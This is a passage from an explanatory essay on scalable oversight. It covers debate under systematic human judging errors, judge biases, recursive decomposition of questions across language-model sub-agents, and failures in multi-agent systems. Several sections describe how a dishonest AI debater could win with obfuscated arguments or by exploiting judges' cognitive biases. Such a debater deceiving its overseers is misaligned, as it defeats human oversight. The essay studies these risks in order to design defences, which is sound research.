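If the errors fall at random, the liar does badly even when the judge gets 10% of the bottom questions wrong. The liar makes the last choice, and there is a 27% chance that the judge gets at least one of the three remaining questions wrong. But the honest debater chooses just before that, and there is only a 2% chance that all three options leave the liar such a question. Over ten levels, the liar's chance of a forced win shrinks to almost zero.

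Both cases assume perfect play by debaters who know exactly what the judge will get wrong. Human errors probably fall between the two. People get whole families of questions wrong for the same reason, so their errors aren't random, but they aren't arranged to help a dishonest debater either.

### An allowance for unknown errors

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says such methods aim to turn hard problems into easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Hilton and Irving asked in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025) what to do if human judgement is unreliable on some of the easier problems and nobody knows which.

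They treat debate as a shortcut for a computation too large to run in full, such as a tree with human answers at the bottom. That computation might be safe if people made no errors or only random ones, yet unsafe if they make systematic ones. Hilton and Irving set aside errors whose location is already known, since other methods can hopefully deal with those. For the rest, they assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions *x* drawn from some distribution ν:

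$$\Pr_{x\sim\nu}[\text{the human answers } x \text{ wrongly}] \le \varepsilon$$

They want an assumption that is sensible in advance, that experiments can check and that leads to a workable method.

The method changes the rules of a debate in which Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may reject questions that make up at most a fraction ε of the distribution, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only when she has an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

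In the transit plan, suppose Alice claims that the first design is cheaper than the second. This is true only at a low discount rate, so her argument needs a human answer about time preferences. Bob rejects that question and Alice loses. If the first design had cost less than the 60 million that the second costs upfront, she could have shown that it was cheaper at any discount rate. The rule therefore favours arguments that avoid questionable judgements, but conclusions that depend on such judgements can't be established under it.

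### Ordinary questions or deep ones

The rule must specify which distribution of questions it uses. Hilton and Irving compare the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally get, with the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to them, and consider the two very different. Debaters might concentrate on questions so alien that nearly all of them fall within the small fraction of natural questions that people get wrong. Good performance on natural questions therefore doesn't make the debate safe.

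Both choices have a drawback. Let ε be one in a thousand, and suppose again that one natural question in a million is about time preferences. If the rule counts natural questions, Bob can reject every question about time preferences and use only a thousandth of his allowance. The debate is then very cautious, but Bob can also reject almost anything else that people seldom ask, so Alice may find it hard to establish anything interesting.

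If the rule counts induced questions, and 1 in 36 of those is about time preferences, Bob can reject only about 1 in 28 of the questions about time preferences, so Alice has a much better chance of winning. But the protection now depends on people erring on at most 1 in 1,000 of the deep questions. If they get every question about time preferences wrong, their error rate is at least 1 in 36, and that condition is not met.

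Researchers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording the questions, but they can't always say what the natural distribution is. Even with a perfect record of the questions, they still have to assume how often people answer them wrongly.

### Cliff, a frozen copy of Bob

Bob can't write down his decision about every possible question, because the list would be far too long. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob sees the root question and before the debate starts. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question. Cliff returns to his saved state after each reply, so he can't change his mind to suit how the debate is going. Alice and Bob both know what Cliff would do.

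To enforce the limit, someone draws sample questions from the chosen distribution and counts how many Cliff rejects. If he rejects none of 3,000, they can be 95% confident that he rejects fewer than one in a thousand. This takes little work because Cliff is a model and only has to say whether he would reject each question, not answer it.

However, Cliff has to anticipate a debate's weak points before the debate happens. Hilton and Irving considered constructing Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but the same question can appear in several branches, and they didn't see how to divide the allowance among those branches. They are also less sure what the method achieves when debaters have limited ability, because Bob can then reject only groups of questions he can describe efficiently.

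A reader doubted that enough arguments would survive. In the reader's example, the judge can reliably say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of all possible programs have any bearing on this one, so Bob can reject all of those, and Alice loses unless she can prove the answer on her own. The objection holds only if Bob chooses his rejections after he sees the root question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Giving him that much power is a worst-case assumption. People's real errors exist before anyone asks the question, but nobody knows where they are.

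The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. One suggestion in the discussion was to give some questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, and see how often they disagree with the ordinary judges. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The second method shows how cautious a project can be while still making progress, but it doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

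### Theorems that tolerate small errors

Hilton and Irving were responding partly to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), their institute's outline of an argument that a debate-trained system is safe. The sketch focuses on a different problem, in which a dishonest debater gives a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. In a tree, this could be a false claim split into a great many plausible subclaims, at least one of which is wrong.

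*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a solution for some problems. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. An honest prover can win if at least one way of splitting the claim is stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover.

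Suppose a conclusion is true only if 100 independent subclaims are all true. If each subclaim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. If each has a probability of 99%, the conclusion's probability falls to 37%, so this way of splitting the claim is unstable. If the conclusion needs only most of the subclaims to be true, the same change hardly matters.

In 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gave a simpler procedure for the same stable problems and proved that no procedure can do better without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. Stability protects against small inaccuracies spread over many answers, but much less against a judge who is confidently wrong about a whole family of questions, because those errors are large and in the same direction. Covering that case would require an assumption about how common such errors are, like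 Hilton and Irving's.

Errors in the evidence can be related too. If Alice cites five studies and all five used the same faulty data, a judge who checks them one at a time may count one mistake as five confirmations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may fail on some research tasks because debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Judges who lean one way

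Early experiments with people had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two that used questions about the same stories. Debate didn't make judges more accurate in the 2022 experiment, but it did in the 2023 one. The later judges couldn't read the story at all, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. The difference in results may come from how much the judges needed help rather than how well they resisted bad arguments.

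A judge's own knowledge can also make a method look safer than it is. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses earlier successes of simple oversight methods and finds that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and people may not have it at all deep in a tree, where few of them know anything about the subject.

The same kind of debate can also make one judge more accurate and another less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's accuracy rose, but the results for two AI judges were mixed. Both started at about 85% in one set of conditions, then GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, though the fall was small enough to be chance. Anyone building a tree that uses a model in place of a person therefore needs to test how that model responds to argument.

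Honest debaters may have some natural advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. That would help judges if those positions were usually correct, but the study used subjective questions, so it couldn't measure accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games, in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system. In all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

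Researchers have started to test debates designed to exploit judges' biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) includes a human study of four biases: sticking to the first figure mentioned, trusting jargon, overlooking fallacies and preferring longer arguments. In each manipulated debate, one side's arguments exploit one of these biases. The plan was for 400 people to judge one debate each, with five people per manipulated debate and 20 per unmanipulated one. This design can show whether a bias shifts judgements on average and whether some biases are stronger than others. But five people are too few to identify which particular debates mislead judges, and those are the debates a dishonest debater would look for.

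*Can we trust the judge* proposes training one debater to exploit known biases while the other stays fixed. It would also analyse judges with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish true claims from false ones and how willing they are to say "true". The judges in Ought's film experiment tended to believe both true and false claims, so they were too willing to say "true" as well as poor at telling the two apart. If researchers can locate such a bias, they can correct for it directly, and Bob's allowance has to cover only the errors that nobody has found yet.

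## Language models that write questions for one another

In the trees now used for practical work, language models both write and answer the subquestions, so nobody has to recruit workers, and software can log every question. The trees described here go no deeper than three levels, but they show what subquestions look like when models write them.

### "What is cognition?"

After its experiments with people, Ought published a programming primer with a recipe for running a whole tree on a language model. Ought's *Asking subquestions* prompts the model to split a question into two to five subquestions that can be answered without the original question. For "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?", the model wrote two definition questions, "What is creatine?" and "What is cognition?", and three about how creatine affects cognition, how it benefits cognition and whether it has side effects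 on cognition.

Ought's *Recursive amplification* adds a depth setting. At depth 0, the model answers only the root question. At depth 1, it answers the five subquestions and reads those answers before it answers the root. At depth 2, it also splits each of the five into subquestions. If each splits into five more, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 questions. When the model answers a subquestion, it sees only that subquestion and the answers to any subquestions below it, not the question above it.

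The replies appear in Ought's *One-step amplification*. Asked "What is creatine?", the model wrote that it is an organic acid that helps supply energy to cells, primarily in the muscles. That is a good answer, but brain cells use creatine too, which is a large part of why people expect it to affect thinking, and someone who knew the root question would probably have mentioned that. The model answered "What is cognition?" with a dictionary definition, although a person reading studies of creatine needs to know whether they measured memory, reaction time or something else. It answered both questions correctly as worded, but without any information about why they were being asked.

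The other three subquestions avoid this problem because they mention both creatine and cognition, but they nearly repeat the root question. If the model split each of them in the same way, 9 of the 25 questions at depth 2 would be near-copies of the root. "What is cognition?" might lead to "What is a mental process?", a question in the philosophy of mind that could just as easily come up under a question about chess or dementia.

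Without the five replies, the model said that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia, but with them it said that the evidence on creatine is mixed. The more cautious answer is probably better, but one example can't show whether the definitions contributed anything. The final prompt also presents the replies as "relevant background information", which does little to prompt the model to question them. Ought leaves showing the model the questions further up the tree as an exercise for readers.

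### One string of text

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for material too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the material in a programming environment. The root model is given the user's question and the length of the material, but not the material itself. It writes code that searches the material, cuts out passages and sends them to sub-agents, which are further calls to the same model or a smaller one.

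A sub-agent that can't delegate receives a single string of text that the root's code has put together. A sub-agent that can delegate receives a text, a query about it and its own programming environment. The root determines whether either receives the user's question. Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the root include examples with and without the user's question. In one, the code copies the question into every request, each time with a different batch of documents. In another, the code requests only a summary of one section.

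One recorded run starts with a long riddle about a town that holds a festival named after a vegetable stew. The user asks who won the beauty pageant at the festival's thirteenth anniversary. GPT-5 searched 1,000 documents for likely keywords, found a promising article and had sub-agents read it. The last sub-agent received only the line "2017 | 13TH:YES | Miss Agoo 2017 | Maria Camille Dalmacio" and an instruction to extract the winner's first and last names, without any middle names. It replied "Maria Dalmacio", the expected answer, without having seen the riddle or the article.

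People seldom send each other requests like this one, but almost anyone could answer it. The missing context could still matter. Agoo is in the Philippines, where a middle name is usually the mother's maiden name and many people have two first names, so "Camille" may well be part of the winner's first name. A sub-agent that had read the article would have been more likely to take this into account.

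In another task, the tree had to label 3,182 trivia questions, such as "What is a tonne?", by the kind of answer they call for. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, wrote code that sent a separate request for each question. If one in a thousand ordinary requests asks for a label of this kind, the density ratio in a tree made almost entirely of such requests is close to 1,000. Yet most people could learn to do the labeling in a few minutes.

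Zhang and colleagues regard the requests at the bottom as essentially ordinary, so when they trained a small model to run such trees, they had it imitate only the root's steps, using 1,000 recorded runs on unrelated tasks. Its scores rose by a median of 28%, which is some evidence that answering the subquestions was not the main difficulty. But a question about transit policy does not naturally break into passages to read and lines to label, as a long document does.

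### Scores with up to three levels

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many levels of sub-agents the root could use. At a maximum depth of 0, the root had no sub-agents and worked only with its code.

| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, questions about software | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, research in 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
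| GPT-5, labelling and counting | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, finding matching pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about software | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, research in 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, labelling and counting | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, finding matching pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

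GPT-5 gained most on the two tasks that need a great many small judgements. Qwen3-Coder often did worse with more levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to programming errors, which have nothing to do with strange questions. Qwen3-Coder makes more of these errors than GPT-5, and its sub-agents repeat them when they write their own code.

The depths in the table are limits, so a tree with a limit of three may rarely have reached that depth. The scores measure only the final answer, which the top-level model can get wrong even when its sub-agents did their work correctly. In one run, Qwen3-Coder used its sub-agents to build what appears to have been the right list of pairs, repeated the work several times, and then ignored the list and returned a wrong answer of its own.

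A smaller study points the other way for two other models. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) gave DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 twenty questions per test. When the task was to find a detail hidden in a long text, DeepSeek scored 100% on its own, 85% with one level of sub-agents and 70% with two. Kimi scored 100% on its own and 90% with either one or two levels. On the labelling task, Kimi fell from 86.6% on its own to 60% with one level and 55% with two. DeepSeek scored 0% on its own because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, but it scored 42.1% with one level and 33.7% with two.

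Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. The evidence is thin, because each test ran only once and DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 70% is a difference of only three questions. In one of the failures, the question asked for the special "magic numbers" mentioned in a text. With two levels of recursion, DeepSeek answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make an atomic nucleus especially stable.

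Wang thinks the recursion made the model lose track of the text. But a sub-agent may have received the question without the text, in which case nuclear physics was a sensible guess. Wang prints the question and the final answer but not the requests in between, which would show which explanation is right.

In theory, deep recursion can solve harder problems than recursion to a fixed depth. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that fixed-depth recursion can solve no more than a single model that manages its memory well, for example by summarising as it goes.

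### When it helps to see less

Hiding the rest of the tree can also make a model more reliable. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compare two ways of learning from the same worked solutions. In their example, a model has to evaluate

$$\text{add}(\text{square}(\text{double}(2)),\,1)$$

keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16 and so 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model reads everything written so far. The other receives each step by itself, such as "square(4)", and passes back only the answer.

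With enough data, both models did well on problems like those in training. On somewhat longer problems, the model that read the whole solution failed badly, while the other stayed accurate. Seeing the whole solution lets a model learn shortcuts, such as copying a number that happened to equal the final answer during training.

This argument requires that the right answer depend only on what the subquestion contains. "Square(4)" meets that condition, but "What is cognition?" doesn't quite, because the most useful answer depends on who is asking.

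Zhang and colleagues took a middle course for a set of long reasoning problems. They added instructions telling the root that a sub-agent never sees the whole problem. The root must copy each subquestion word for word, include any earlier results the subquestion depends on, and check every reply before using it. One suggested check is to ask again with different instructions and accept the answer only if the two replies agree. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

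| GPT-5.2 | All problems | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| With sub-agents | 50.6 | 5.6 |
| With sub-agents and the added instructions | 65.6 | 32.0 |

The instructions also forbade the root to solve the problems itself in code, so self-contained subquestions may account for only part of the improvement.

### Instructions for a team of researchers

In June 2025, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*. In that system, a lead agent plans the research and writes a task for each sub-agent. According to Simon Willison's post *Anthropic* (2025), which quotes the article at length, every sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query.

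ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* explains that Anthropic adopted these detailed instructions because sub-agents given vague ones duplicated one another's work or left gaps, as happened with research on the semiconductor shortage. In such a case, each sub-agent may do its own task reasonably well, and the fault becomes visible only when someone compares their work.

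Teaching slides from UT Austin give an example of a better instruction. The lead asks an agent for measured costs of agent teams, from official Anthropic sources only, in at most five claims with the supporting passages, rather than asking it to research sub-agents and say what matters. The instruction specifies what to do and when to stop, but not why anyone wants the figures. Someone deciding whether to buy such a system would want different figures from someone estimating its electricity use.

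In 2025, Cemri and colleagues collected failures like these. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection now has 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems and sorts failures into 14 kinds, grouped under system design, cooperation between agents, and the checking of results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists ambiguous specifications and unclear roles among the design problems. The kinds defined in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) include withholding information that another agent needs and not asking for help when the data are unclear or incomplete. In Ought's recipe, a model has no way to ask for clarification, because the program sends only answers back up.

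*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Cemri and colleagues tried better role definitions and better coordination and found them insufficient. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes a passage in which they also expected that better models alone would not be enough. They made that forecast with the models of 2025, and today's are far more capable.

The 14 kinds also leave out many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 failures from software projects and classified 39 of them as fitting none of the 14. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that hold private information for different people. Some of the failures it lists have no counterpart among the 14. Others are sharper forms of the original kinds, such as distorting the scope of a delegated task, which is close to what happens when a subquestion no longer serves its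 purpose.

All these lists sort failures by kind, not by depth, so they can't show whether vague instructions do more harm further down. Someone with the recorded runs could find out by noting the level at which each failure began.

### Passing a text along a line of models

Some experiments go far beyond three levels, but they pass on a text instead of splitting a question. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) told a model to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then gave its output to another copy with the same instruction, and continued for 50 steps. The experiment used 20 starting texts and six models, all now old.

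For each property of a text, such as its length, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start. If *I* is the line's intercept and *s* its slope, then repeating the chain would lead towards

$$x^* = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

as long as *s* lies between −1 and 1. With an intercept of 200 characters and a slope of 0.6, for example, a text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 800 after one chain and 680 after two, and approach 500. Perez and colleagues found such a point for every model, instruction and property. The pull towards it, measured as 1 − *s*, was stronger when the instruction left more freedom.

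However, this measure shows how little a chain's results depend on its starting point, not whether the texts settle. If the chains had scattered the texts at random, the slope would be near zero and the pull would look as strong as possible. For offensive language, the texts did settle, and their scores quickly gathered near zero.

Results after one step also predicted later results poorly. When models took inspiration from each text, Mistral-7B looked less offensive than Llama3-8B after one step but much more offensive after nine. Similarly, a developer who tests models only on questions near the root could pick the wrong model.

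Rephrasing alone leads to a repeating pattern. In Wang, Li and colleagues' *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models rephrased sentences 15 times in a row, and each version came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. A sentence about the American Senate kept alternating between a "safeguard" that stops the majority from "dominating" the minority and a "protection" that stops the majority from "overpowering" the minority. On a scale where 1 means every version exactly repeats the one from two rounds earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.81. The pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four prompts or between four models.

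The texts also became more predictable to language models, including models that hadn't written them. So text from deep in a chain may be more predictable to a model than the human sentence it started from, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translates documents into other languages and back, and finds that this distorts their information.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to subquestions. Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates at every round, which favours stock phrases. They also expect cycles mainly in tasks that a model can undo, such as translation, and nobody could recover a question about buses from the subquestion "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences". But a model has a good deal of freedom in how it splits a question. If freedom strengthens the pull here too, deep subquestions will depend more on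 the model's habits and less on what the user asked. Testers would then see the same kinds of question repeatedly, which would make them easier to cover.

### A person reading one request

Language models learned much of what they know from text that people wrote for each other, so they may have had little practice with requests from other models. Developers can use the logs to measure how unusual these requests are at each depth, and add the unusual kinds to their tests and training data.

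A person who checks a request from deep in the tree has the same difficulty as the model that answered it. They can easily see that "Maria Dalmacio" follows from the line and the instruction, but not whether the line came from the right article. The definition of cognition looks like a good answer until they learn that the question was about creatine. Unlike the model, a person can check the questions higher in the tree if the audit gives them access to the log. An audit that doesn't will make the tree look more reliable than it is.

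People still can't read everything. If an auditor checks a random 300 of the 3,182 trivia labels and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. About 31 labels could still be wrong, which is enough to change the answer when the root question is which of two labels is more common and the counts are close.
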